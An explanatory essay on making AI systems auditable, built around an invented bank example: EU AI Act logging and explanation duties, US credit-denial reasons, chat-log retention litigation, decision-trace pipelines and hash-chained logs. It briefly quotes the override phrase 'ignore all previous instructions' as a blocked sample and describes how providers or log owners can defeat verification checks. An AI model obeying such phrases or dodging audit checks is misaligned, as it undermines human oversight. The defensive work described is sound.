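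Differences in hardware also weaken the check. When Karvonen and colleagues accepted results from several types of processor as honest, the simple average could no longer reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 in one of the three models. An auditor without the seed can measure how improbable the recorded tokens are under her copy of the model, but detecting some faults this way takes five to ten times as many samples. A dishonest provider can also defeat this measure by adjusting the temperature.

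This kind of check could help find faults like one at Anthropic, cited by Karvonen and colleagues, that for weeks kept the most likely tokens from being chosen and put Thai or Chinese characters in answers to some English prompts. But an outsider can run the check only if she has the model's weights. For closed models, *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes that the provider publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its model and return another with every answer, which commits the provider to the scores it calculated. Auditors would then check randomly chosen requests without seeing the weights. A full mathematical proof of each calculation would be stronger evidence, but one system that Karvonen and colleagues cite needs about 2,646 seconds per token for a small model, or about nine days for a 300-token answer.

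### A reproduced answer is still unexplained

Qin and colleagues point out that software that always returned the same meaningless token would be perfectly deterministic. Similarly, an exact replay could return the bank's "No, you can repay at any time without a charge" a thousand times. That would confirm the record and show that nobody had altered the text later, but the auditor still wouldn't know why the model wrote it.

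Exact replay does help with the tests she could use to find out, because it rules out the server's load as the reason for a difference. But it may also lead her to think that one run of each test is enough. Suppose she deletes the variable-rate passage, keeps the seed and gets the correct answer. If "No" and "Usually" were almost tied, deleting an unrelated passage might have had the same effect, so she still needs many seeds and the same control as before.

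## What the law requires to be recorded and explained

So far the bank has kept records because it needs them to investigate mistakes. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages, will require it to keep them for certain systems. Most of the Act's duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. These systems must log events automatically, the companies that supply and use them must keep the logs, and people can ask for an explanation of some decisions based on the systems' output.

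Suppose the bank operates in the EU and uses two systems built on language models. One ranks applicants for mortgage adviser jobs. The other drafts letters to customers, which an employee checks and sends. The first is almost certainly high-risk and the second probably isn't, even if both use the same model.

### Which of the two systems is high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists the uses that make a stand-alone system high-risk. In employment, they include targeting job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. In May 2026, the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* for consultation. The draft counts tools that score, rank or shortlist candidates as high-risk, including when they are used to recruit freelancers, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment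 Spotlight*.

The bank can't avoid the classification by leaving the final choice to a recruiter. Under the draft, a tool may still be high-risk if its output heavily influences which candidates advance, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*. The Act exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task. This exemption never covers systems that profile people, which include tools that score applicants from their CVs.

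Whether the letter drafter is high-risk under Annex III depends on its intended purpose. Letters about fees or a change of address match none of the listed uses, so a system intended only for these is not high-risk under Annex III. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that the draft guidelines assess several systems as one if together they materially influence a decision about a person. Annex III covers the assessment of people's creditworthiness, so a bank that connected the drafter to its loan-scoring model would want to show that the drafter only puts into words a decision already made.

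The duties also depend on a company's role. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. A bank that buys a ranking tool is normally the deployer, but it can become a provider without writing any software. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), this happens when a company uses a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose or creates an agent to sift CVs. A recruiter who pastes 190 applications into the bank's general assistant and asks for the best 20 could give the bank a provider's duties, including the duty to build in logging.

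### What Article 12 requires in the log

The central rule, on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, is that high-risk systems must technically allow for the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. Under the article, the recorded events must help to identify situations in which the system presents a risk or has been substantially modified, help the provider monitor the system after it goes on sale, and help the deployer monitor it in use.

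Article 12 specifies what logs must contain at a minimum for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. Article 12 has no such list for a tool that ranks applicants, so its provider has to work out which events matter, and two careful providers could produce quite different logs.

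Suppose the log for one applicant reads "application 112, model version 3.2, score 61, rank 48 of 190, not opened by recruiter". This log would help the bank find out if scores fell for every applicant over 50 after a move to version 3.2, but it would not show why application 112 scored 61. Article 12 doesn't mention reasons, system prompts, sampling settings or alternative answers the system rejected, though a provider could decide that it needs some of these to detect a risk.

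*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions are not enough to comply when people and AI systems work together. It attributes many serious failures to confusion over who was responsible for what, or to oversight that nobody really exercised, and so calls for a minimum record of the interaction as well. This goes further than the wording of Article 12, but it fits the recruitment case. "Not opened by recruiter" may be the most important entry in the line, since it shows that the ranking alone ended this person's application.

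Technical standards should eventually make the duty more definite. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been drafting one on logging by AI systems, ISO/IEC 24970, which became a draft international standard in 2025. A standard creates a presumption of conformity with the Act only when the European bodies have adopted it and the EU has published its reference in the Official Journal, so publication by ISO would not be enough. In May 2026, Data Protection Report listed three European drafts that had reached public enquiry, on risk management, cybersecurity and quality management, and noted that most of the others were still in preparation. A developer can use the ISO draft as a guide to what to log, but can't yet cite it as proof of compliance.

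### Who keeps the logs, and for how long

Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26(6) requires deployers, to keep the automatically generated logs under their control. They must keep them for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Both articles single out data protection law as a possible reason for a different period (activeMind.legal, *Article 19*; European Commission, *Article 26*). Financial institutions already subject to EU rules on internal governance keep these logs with the documentation that financial services law requires.

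The phrase "under their control" matters a great deal for rented software. If the ranking tool runs on the vendor's servers and the bank sees only a list of names, the vendor probably controls most of the log. The bank then has to keep whatever it can export, which may prove to be very little in an investigation. It would be wise for the bank to secure access to the log in its contract, because neither article gives it a right to the vendor's copy.

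Six months is also short for recruitment. An applicant whom the bank rejects in January may not hear until September that others with similar backgrounds were also rejected. If the bank deleted its logs after six months, it could no longer check them. The words "appropriate to the intended purpose" arguably require a longer period, perhaps at least as long as a rejected applicant has to bring a discrimination claim.

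These articles don't entitle the applicant to see the log, but a national body that enforces equality law may have more access. Under the amended Act, it can ask the market surveillance authority, which polices AI products, for documentation it needs for its work, and that authority can obtain the documentation from the provider or the deployer.

### The right to an explanation

Under Article 86, a person affected by a decision can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page. The right applies when the deployer based the decision on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way. The person must also consider that the decision harms their health,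 safety or fundamental rights.

The Article 86 right doesn't cover AI systems in critical infrastructure, or uses for which EU or national law restricts it. It also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The closest existing right is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets people ask for meaningful information about the logic behind certain automated decisions. According to an opinion published by the research programme AlgoSoc, Article 86 is likely to have limited practical effect, partly because it remains secondary to the GDPR right and covers only high-risk systems.

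Article 86 of the EU AI Act may give job applicants a stronger right to an explanation than the GDPR does. The GDPR right is clearest for decisions that software makes alone, so a bank can argue that it doesn't apply because a recruiter decided. Article 86 covers any decision taken "on the basis of" the output, so a recruiter's involvement doesn't remove the right. For the applicant ranked 48th, a useful explanation might be that the tool ranked all 190 applications, the recruiter read only the first 20, and her lack of a mortgage qualification counted most against her.

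The bank could take the first two facts from its log. To establish the third, it would need a scoring method that can be broken down or a test like those auditors run on stated reasons, such as adding the qualification to her application and rescoring it many times. Article 86 specifies neither method. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must let people challenge a decision effectively. "Your application scored below our threshold" would not meet that standard, because the applicant couldn't tell whether the tool had misread her CV.

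The EU's Court of Justice interpreted the GDPR right similarly in February 2025, in a case where a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract after an automated credit check. It ruled that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, and that providing a formula is not enough. The court suggested that explaining how much different personal data would have changed the result might help.

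These requirements don't cover tone or format as such. If the bank's rejection email is curt, or lists its reasons in bullet points, Article 86 gives the applicant no right to know why. Wording could matter if it influenced the decision. For example, if the ranking tool also writes a one-line summary of each applicant, and the recruiter passes over someone described as "enthusiastic but unfocused", the summary looks like one of the main elements of the decision. The bank should then be able to say what in the application led to that description. A log containing only the sentence and the time it was created would not show this.

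### The dates after the 2026 Omnibus

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days before that date because the standards and the national authorities were not ready. Articles 12, 19 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems in Annex III, including the ranking tool. They apply from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems covered by the EU product laws in Annex I, such as AI safety components in medical devices.

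It is less clear whether Article 86 applies yet. The Omnibus postponed three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so formally it has applied since 2 August 2026. Austria's social affairs ministry gave the same date in a consumer manual written before the change (Sozialministerium, 2025). But the right depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed.

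Another amendment further weakens an early claim. For a system already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply, the Act binds the provider and deployer only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. Every ranking tool in use today is in this group, so an applicant rejected in October 2026 would probably do better to rely on the GDPR.

The same amendment could leave old tools outside the logging duties for years. If a provider sells the first copy of a ranking tool in November 2027, it can keep selling identical copies after December without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Software built on language models changes often, so the exemption may not last long for the bank's tool, but the Act leaves some doubt about which changes are significant. The bank would need a dated history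 of its models and prompts to show that the design had not changed.

### What remains for the letter drafter

The Act's transparency rules took effect on 2 August 2026 (Kowalski, 2026). One rule requires providers of systems that generate text to mark that text as AI-generated in a form that software can read. Providers whose systems were already on the market have until 2 December 2026 to comply. The rule exempts tools that only assist with standard editing, which would cover a spelling corrector but probably not a system that writes whole letters.

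| Duty under the AI Act | Tool that ranks job applicants | Tool that drafts ordinary customer letters |
|---|---|---|
| Log events automatically (Article 12) | Provider | None |
| Keep logs for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26(6)) | Provider and deployer, for the logs each controls | None |
| Tell people that the system is used in decisions about them (Article 26(11)) | Deployer | None |
| Explain a decision on request (Article 86) | Deployer | None |
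| Mark generated text (Article 50(2)) | Provider, for any text the tool writes | Provider |

A mark shows the reader that a machine wrote the letter, but it doesn't record the system prompt, the catalogue pages or the release check. The customer who was told she could repay her mortgage without a charge would have no right under the AI Act to learn why. She may have rights under consumer and banking law because the statement was wrong, and data protection law gives her access to her personal data, but none of these laws requires the bank to explain the letter's wording.

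### Specific reasons for refusing credit in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender that denies a consumer credit application to give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet internal standards. The duty is the same whether a person, a simple scorecard or a neural network assessed the application.

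Lenders usually meet it with reason codes, short standard labels such as "length of employment". The official commentary on Regulation B advises against giving more than four, since a longer list is unlikely to help. It also describes two acceptable ways to choose them when a lender uses a scoring system. The lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average points of a reference group, and reports the factors with the largest shortfalls:

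shortfall(i) = average points of the reference group on factor i − applicant's points on factor i

The reference group can be applicants who only just passed, or all applicants. In this invented example, the applicant has 130 points and needs 175.

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of card limits in use | 15 | 45 | 30 | 50 | 35 |
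| Length of credit history | 20 | 35 | 15 | 60 | 40 |
| Missed payments | 40 | 50 | 10 | 55 | 15 |
| Income | 55 | 50 | −5 | 60 | 5 |

Both methods produce the same two main reasons, but in a different order. If the lender gave only the top reason, it would tell her to pay down her cards under the first method, and under the second that her credit history was too short, which she can do little about. Both reasons accurately reflect the scorecard, because those points made up her total. A trace would have to include the reference group as well as the codes, or nobody could check how the lender had chosen between the two reasons.

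A lender can't work out the reasons for a complex model's decision by subtracting points, as it can with a points-based score. In a May 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer finance, took the view that a lender may not use a complex model if doing so prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand its own model is no defence. The bureau also warned that a lender using a method that approximates a model's reasons after the event must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for some models.

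A second circular, in September 2023, addressed Regulation B's sample form, which lists common reasons. Some lenders treated the list as complete, and the bureau objected that the closest reason on it may still be wrong. If a model marked an applicant down because of her profession, "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" would probably not be an adequate explanation. A lender that cut someone's credit limit because of where she shopped would have to give more detail than "purchasing history".

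These circulars may no longer represent the bureau's policy. In May 2025, under new leadership, the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in a single notice and announced that it would issue guidance only where necessary. But the circulars never had the force of law, and the notice did not change the statute or Regulation B, so lenders must still give specific reasons. A change in policy affects how likely the bureau is to pursue a lender whose reasons are vague or wrong.

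Under the American rule, a drafting tool can also create a legal problem by changing only the style. Suppose the scoring system produces the reason "proportion of balances to credit limits too high", and the tool, instructed to be kind, writes that the bank "was unable to help on this occasion in view of your overall financial picture". The letter is gentler but no longer gives the specific reason. A lender can prevent this by letting the model write only the surrounding text and having ordinary software copy in the reason unchanged, as Microsoft's engineers did with severity levels in their shift summaries.

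### Retention against privacy: the ChatGPT logs

An AI system's log contains whatever people typed into the system. The ranking tool's log contains CVs, and an assistant's log may contain details of people's illnesses, debts and quarrels. EU data protection law forbids companies to keep personal data longer than they need it, but an auditor would like them to keep it for as long as someone could complain. OpenAI faced the same conflict in 2025 in the US copyright case brought by the *New York Times* and joined with other publishers' claims.

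The publishers claim that ChatGPT reproduces their articles, and they wanted its answers as evidence. OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days, and the publishers argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall were especially likely to delete theirs. On 13 May 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered the company to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete, until further notice. This included chats that users had asked it to delete or that privacy laws might require it to delete.

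OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its promises to users, most of whom had nothing to do with the dispute, and called the demand speculative. The district judge, Sidney Stein, rejected the objection in June. The order covered the free service, the ordinary paid plans and most developers who used the API, but not ChatGPT's enterprise and education customers or developers whose contracts said OpenAI would store nothing. OpenAI kept the preserved chats in a separate store that only a small legal and security team could open.

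OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement the court approved in October. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved for the case and continue preserving chats from certain accounts that the publishers had identified.

By then the parties were arguing about how many conversations the publishers could read. The publishers had asked for 120 million, and OpenAI had offered a sample of 20 million with identifying details removed. OpenAI later proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant conversations, arguing that more than 99.99% of the sample had nothing to do with the case. In November Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, and Stein upheld her decision in January 2026. The judges considered that the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a confidentiality order protected users well enough.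 They also accepted that conversations without copied articles could be relevant, for instance to OpenAI's defence that its use of the publishers' articles was fair.

OpenAI's privacy concern was reasonable, since deleting a name from a conversation doesn't delete what the person wrote about her divorce. The publishers were also reasonable to worry about the evidence, because if OpenAI had chosen which conversations to disclose, they would have had to trust its search. A random sample avoids that problem, but it exposes many people whose chats turn out to be irrelevant.

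## An audit-ready pipeline, its record and its delays

The law leaves the bank to design most of its own record. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) offers one design, for companies that run small language models on their own computers. These companies can't count on a provider's safety checks, so they have to build their own. SafeShield uses only existing checks to detect bad requests and answers. It assigns each check a decision and specifies what the checks pass to one another and what the system records.

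### Four decisions around one answer

The system first decides whether to admit a request. It admits any request that matches a list of harmless patterns without further tests. It rejects any other request that matches a rule for known attacks, or that is flagged by Llama Prompt Guard 2, a classifier for attempts to manipulate a model. A request that imitates a harmless pattern therefore skips both of these tests.

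Routing then determines how to handle the request. The system finds similar example questions supplied by the operator and has a language model name the customer's intent. If a message suggests a risk of self-harm, for instance, the system adds a special instruction to the prompt. On Banking77, a collection of banking questions sorted into 77 intents, SafeShield named the correct intent 82.7% of the time. A bank with equally fine categories could expect it to mislabel about one question in six.

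For the evidence decision, the system searches a document collection and scores how well the passages match. If any passages reach a set threshold, they go into the prompt and the trace reads "grounded". If none do, the model still answers, using what it learned in training, and the trace reads "ungrounded". A bank would probably prefer that the system not answer a question about fees without supporting passages.

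The last decision is whether to release the answer. Two checks screen it for harmful content, one using rules and the other using the meaning of the text. A third check generates several more answers and compares them, since inconsistent answers may be made up. If the search returned passages, the model also checks whether they support the answer. When an answer fails, the customer gets a safe substitute.

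SafeShield's decision trace has five fields for each decision:

- **Responsibility:** which of the four decisions this is.
- **Policy:** the rule, threshold or classifier verdict behind it.
- **Evidence:** what the stage consulted, such as matched patterns, passages or similarity scores.
- **Outcome:** for example "admit", "grounded" or "block".
- **Context:** the request's identifier, the time and other details of the run.

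The trace includes passes as well as blocks, because letting a request continue is also a decision. In one sample record, a request beginning "ignore all previous instructions" stops at admission after 0 milliseconds, and the record lists the rule that blocked it. In a second, the question "What is the capital of France?" passes every stage in 917 milliseconds. The bank's wrong answer about the repayment charge also passed every stage, so a log of blocks alone would have omitted it.

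Bernstein's *Decision log*, the documentation of a tool that assigns tasks to AI models, describes a log that also stores the rejected options for each routing decision, with their scores and the reasons for rejecting them. Each entry links to any earlier decision that led to it. The log limits the length of the list of rejected options so that a faulty router can't fill the disk. One setting turns off the log while routing continues unchanged, so an auditor should check that setting before interpreting an empty file.

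### Rejections without effect, checks without evidence

Zhou and colleagues ran two ablations that kept the checks but cut the links between them. In the first, the system still recorded every rejection at admission but processed the request anyway. It stopped 54.0% of 200 harmful requests, down from 81.5%. Later filters and the model's own refusals presumably stopped that 54.0%. The share of harmless requests refused barely changed, from 10.0% to 9.5%.

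The admission entries would look the same in both versions. An auditor can find the fault only by comparing each outcome with the next entry, because a rejected request should have no answer attached. Software can run this comparison over the whole log.

In the second ablation, the release check no longer received the passages behind the answer. Its accuracy on 200 examples fell from 96.0% to 69.5%. It mostly erred by blocking good answers. The share it blocked rose from 5.5% to 34.0%, while the answers it released were about as faithful to the passages as before.

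This check would probably miss the bank's error even with the passages, because it tests whether the retrieved text supports the answer, and the passage on variable-rate mortgages does support "no charge". In a related test by Zhou and colleagues, the search placed the right passage among its top three results every time, but the nine other passages were on unrelated subjects. The bank's two passages are on nearly the same subject and differ in the one fact that matters.

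The comparison with fresh answers might work better here. In the invented test of the bank's request, 30% of replies were "no charge", so five fresh answers would all repeat the error only about once in 400 tries. In general, though, this check is weak. Given one false and one correct answer, it ranks the false one as more suspect 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It also can't detect an error that the model makes every time.

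### What SafeShield's 297 milliseconds measured

SafeShield took an average of 297 milliseconds per request when Zhou and colleagues tested it on 400 harmful prompts. The average was this low because the admission check stopped most of the prompts before the model wrote anything. When the researchers removed that check, more requests reached the model and the final checks, and the average rose to 4,008 milliseconds. With neither the admission check nor the final checks, it was 2,436 milliseconds.

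Ordinary customers ask harmless questions, which go through every stage, so their delay should be closer to the larger figures. The difference of about 1.6 seconds suggests how long the final checks take, though Zhou and colleagues warn against treating such differences as a stage's duration. Length also affects the delay, as the one-line question about France took less than a second.

Zhou and colleagues also ran the complete system on 600 test scenarios, and it handled 102 wrongly. They argue that the traces let an investigator find the stage at which each error first becomes visible, but they did not report how often this worked or test whether human auditors could use the traces. All their main experiments used one small model. SafeShield also processes each question separately, so it lacks the context to interpret a bank customer's follow-up such as "And if I wait until April?"

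### From one request to versions and approvals

SafeShield's trace can show that an answer scored above a threshold, but not who set the threshold. To record that, the bank needs the audit trail that Ojewale and colleagues propose. Every event in the trail has the same core fields, including a time, an actor, an event type and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. If each decision trace carries the deployment's identifier, an auditor can go from one customer's answer to everything the bank recorded about the system that produced it.

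Software records some of these events automatically, such as changes to the serving configuration. The rest are approvals, attestations and risk waivers (temporary exemptions from the normal controls), which people enter through a short form with fields for the owner, reason and scope. Because all events share one format, software can enforce rules across them. Ojewale and colleagues give the example of a high-risk system in which no deployment may finish without an earlier approval that covers it.

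They suggest storing fingerprints and redacted summaries of conversations in the trail, with pointers to fuller logs that fewer people can open. Exports for auditors can also be recorded as events, so the bank knows who has looked at which evidence.

TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs* gives corporate security chiefs a similar checklist, which includes who changed the model, when they changed it, and the model's reasoning. The bank should label that reasoning as untested.

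### How a hash chain exposes changes

A hash is a short fingerprint that software calculates from a text. With SHA-256, the method most of these systems use, changing a single comma produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share one. A hash chain includes each entry's fingerprint in the calculation of the next:

h(i) = SHA-256(entry i, h(i − 1))

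To verify the log, an auditor recalculates every fingerprint from the first entry onwards and compares the results with the stored ones. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes how different kinds of tampering show up. If somebody edits an entry, its stored fingerprint no longer matches its contents. If somebody deletes an entry or swaps two, the next entry refers to the wrong predecessor. A forged entry can refer to its predecessor correctly, but the genuine entry after it still refers to its original predecessor. In a test, Nakrani's software detected all 2,000 such changes, as the construction implies it should.

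The idea is much older than language models. *VCT* (2026) applies it to conversations and credits Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey with a scheme that combines a hash chain with keys that change over time. An attacker who breaks into the computer can't alter earlier entries undetected, since the keys that protected them are gone.

A plain chain protects less well against the log's owner. Nakrani concedes that whoever controls the storage can change an entry and recalculate everything after it, and the new chain will still verify. Including a secret key in the calculation prevents outsiders from doing this. In *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026), a keyed chain detected all 500 tampering attempts, including one in which the forger also updated the following entry. But the bank holds the key to its own log, so it could still rewrite entries undetected. *Agent Flight Recorder*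 (2026) raises the same objection to Amazon's cloud logs, whose protection depends on trusting Amazon and fails if Amazon is a party to the dispute.

The usual remedy is to send the latest fingerprint at regular intervals to an outside party, such as a timestamping service. If the bank does this every hour, it can rewrite undetected only the entries made since the last fingerprint was sent.

An outside fingerprint also protects the end of the log. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain shows nobody has truncated it, but this works only if the auditor knows what the last fingerprint should be. If the bank cuts off the final ten entries, the rest still forms a valid chain.

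No chain can prove that an entry was true when the system wrote it. If the bank's software recorded "temperature 0.2" but the provider ignored the setting, the chain will preserve the wrong value. The recorded model name can be wrong in the same way. To check the name, an auditor needs a method such as *IMMACULATE*, in which she reveals that she is an auditor only after receiving the answer, so the provider can't treat her request specially.

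A chain also can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) describes a partial safeguard, in which the software writes an entry before and after each call to a model. A first entry without a second shows that something went wrong in between. The paper's experiment failed its own reliability test despite a technically flawless record. The scores from a release check can likewise be wrong even when they are logged perfectly.

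The bank can also delete text for privacy without breaking the chain. Nakrani's entries may hold a document's fingerprint instead of its text, so the bank can store the text separately and delete it when the retention period ends. It should add random characters to short messages before fingerprinting them, because otherwise anyone could guess a message such as "yes" and check it against the fingerprint.

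### A full record for the early-repayment question

The table is an invented record of the bank's wrong answer. It combines SafeShield's fields with the bank system's other output decisions. The record covers request 4471 at 14:02 on 6 October 2026, in deployment D-31.

| Decision | Outcome | Rule or score | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | Admitted | No attack rule matched; manipulation score 0.02, limit 0.50 | "Is there a fee if I repay my mortgage early?" |
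| Routing | Small model; intent "early repayment" | Score 0.91; next was "overpayment", 0.64 | Five most similar example questions |
| Instructions | System prompt, version 14 | Setting of deployment D-31 | Fingerprint of the full prompt as sent |
| Evidence | Grounded | Threshold 0.70 | First the variable-rate passage, 0.84; then the fixed-rate passage, 0.81. No account data requested |
| Format | Free text | No schema for this intent | None |
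| Generation | "No, you can repay at any time without a charge" | Temperature 0.2, seed 5519 | Model version and fingerprint of the answer |
| Selection | None | One candidate | None |
| Release | Released | No forbidden phrase; harm score 0.01, limit 0.50; support score 0.88, minimum 0.80 | Both retrieved passages |
| Display | Plain text, no source link | App setting | None |

No single entry looks alarming. The most useful one is probably "No account data requested", which shows that the assistant answered a question about this customer's mortgage without finding out which type of mortgage she had. The release check didn't consult her account either, but compared the answer with the retrieved passages.

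The deployment number leads to two events in the audit trail. On 2 September the bank's model risk committee approved the assistant for general information about products. On 21 September a product manager added the instruction to be brief and reassuring. The bank classed this as a style change, so nobody had to approve it. A second problem is that no rule in the software enforced the committee's limit on what the assistant could be used for.

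After the complaint, the bank runs the counterfactual tests and writes to the customer:

> On 6 October our assistant told you that you could repay your mortgage without a charge. That was wrong. Your rate is fixed until 31 March 2027, and a 2% charge applies until then. The assistant did not check which type of mortgage you have, and information about variable-rate mortgages contributed to its answer. You can ask our complaints team to review the charge.

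The auditor gets the record, the two events and the test results, which show that both the variable-rate passage and the instruction to be reassuring raised the error rate. She also learns that the bank has not tested the influence of the old customer-service transcripts, and that the release check had no access to the account.

The bank left the instruction out of its letter. It could defend this, since the customer can do nothing about a system prompt and the bank claimed only that the passage "contributed". But if the instruction turns out to have misled hundreds of people, leaving it out would look evasive. An auditor can at least compare the letter with the record sentence by sentence and see which causes the bank mentioned.

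### Writing the log and checking the answer

Writing the record takes little time. *CascadeLedger* (2026) reports that its recorder added a median of 0.24 milliseconds to a request and stored about 1.2 kilobytes, not counting the text of the answers. Nakrani measured 22 microseconds per event, or about 0.2 milliseconds for the nine decisions in the table. He compared this with adding entries to a list in memory, so a bank that waits for a remote database to confirm each entry will take longer.

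Verification can happen later. Nakrani's software checked 100,000 events in 1.2 seconds. At that rate, a bank that answers 10,000 questions a day and records nine events for each would need about half a minute to check a month's log.

The bank could write its log in the background, but if the server crashed after showing an answer and before saving the entry, the bank would have no record of that answer. For important answers, it makes sense to save the record before showing the answer and accept the extra millisecond or so.

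A release check is different because it holds back the answer. The following budget is illustrative. Suppose the first token arrives after 0.4 seconds, the model then writes 80 tokens a second, the answer has 400 tokens, and each check takes 0.3 seconds. The model finishes after

0.4 + 400 / 80 = 5.4 seconds

If the system checks the whole answer before showing it, the customer sees nothing for 5.7 seconds. If it checks pieces of 50 tokens, the first piece is ready after 0.4 + 50 / 80, or about 1.0 seconds, and appears at 1.3 seconds.

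| Design | First words | Complete answer |
|---|---|---|
| No check, or text shown before the check | 0.4 s | 5.4 s |
| 50-token pieces, checked while the model keeps writing | 1.3 s | 5.7 s |
| 50-token pieces, model pauses during each check | 1.3 s | 7.8 s |
| Whole answer | 5.7 s | 5.7 s |

Checking the answer in pieces as the model writes it lets the customer see something 4.4 seconds sooner than checking the whole answer at once, and both methods finish at the same time. Each check must take less than the 0.625 seconds the model needs to write the next piece, or the pieces queue up.

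The smallest possible piece is a single token. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a check that gives a verdict after every token, and estimates that it adds delay only when it is slower than the model. The check took 22.2 milliseconds per token for one answer and 23.7 when it handled 64 answers at once, while the model in the budget needs 12.5. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) explains that the text then appears at roughly the speed of the check. The customer would see the first word almost at once, but would get about 42 tokens a second and wait almost ten seconds for the full answer.

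### Streaming against release checks

Streaming, which shows an answer as the model writes it, conflicts with any check that needs the whole answer. Suppose the customer reads that her fixed rate ends on 31 March and, 100 tokens later, that she can repay without a charge from 1 March. Each sentence might pass a check on its own, but together they contradict each other.

NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, the instructions for a toolkit that adds checks to language models, describes checking output in pieces, usually of 200 tokens. Each check also covers the last 50 tokens of the previous piece. This catches a fault in a sentence that runs across the boundary, but it could miss a contradiction between two statements 100 tokens apart. A check that covers all the output so far would find the contradiction, but the customer would already have seen the first statement.

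Vendors have chosen different defaults. NVIDIA's toolkit shows each piece of a response to the user before checking it. If the check fails, the stream ends with an error, but the user has already read the text. According to *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, AWS holds each piece back until the check is complete, unless the developer chooses the faster mode. That mode can't mask sensitive information, and users may see unsuitable text before the scan finishes.

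NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output* reports an average time to first token of 0.55 with streaming and 3.68 without, presumably in seconds. The test sent only 20 requests to GPT-4o, using what NVIDIA calls a very basic script. It also used the setting that shows text before checking it, so part of the gain comes from letting users see unchecked text.

Partial answers are also harder to judge. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks an answer one sentence at a time, rereading what came before, while the model writes the next sentence hidden from the user. Across five collections, it caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.4% of safe ones at some point. Checks designed for complete answers can do much worse on unfinished ones. On the *SentGuard* collection, which may favour the paper's own method, Llama Guard 3 flagged 59% of safe answers at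 some point.

These tools look for harmful content. "No, you can repay at any time without a charge" is polite and harmless, so it would pass all of them. To catch it, the bank has to compare the claim with the customer's account, which it can't do until the model has finished writing the claim.

### Light and strict designs

The bank doesn't need the same protection for every question. A customer who is told the wrong opening hours for a branch may waste a trip, but a wrong answer about an early-repayment charge on a £150,000 balance could cost her £3,000.

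| | Light design: opening hours | Strict design: fees and charges |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Page from the bank's website | Customer's account and the page for her type of mortgage |
| Wording | Free prose | Software inserts amounts and dates; the model writes the rest |
| Release check | In pieces, while the model writes | Whole answer, compared with the account |
| If evidence is missing | Assistant admits it and gives a link | An employee takes over |
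| Record | Settings, versions and fingerprints, saved in the background | Full text, passages and scores, saved before release |
| Change to the prompt | Dated entry with an author | Tests and an approval first |

The light design removes little freedom. Developers can still change the prompt the same afternoon, though not anonymously, and the model can still choose its own words. A customer will occasionally see an answer break off halfway because a later piece failed its check.

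Under the strict design, the model can't choose how to state a charge, make a reasonable guess when a page is missing, or give a quick answer that it corrects later. Developers have to rerun the tests whenever they adjust the tone. Exact replay would slow these requests down, whereas a simple fixed schema would add only a few milliseconds. The full text stays in storage for as long as a customer could complain.

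Short answers can reduce the wait below the budgeted time. At 80 tokens a second, a 60-token answer is complete after 1.15 seconds, and with a 0.3-second check the customer sees it after about 1.5 seconds. A bank could therefore check every fee answer in full by keeping the answers short. But a limit on length can harm the content, as Anthropic found with Claude Code, and 60 tokens may not leave room to state an exception.

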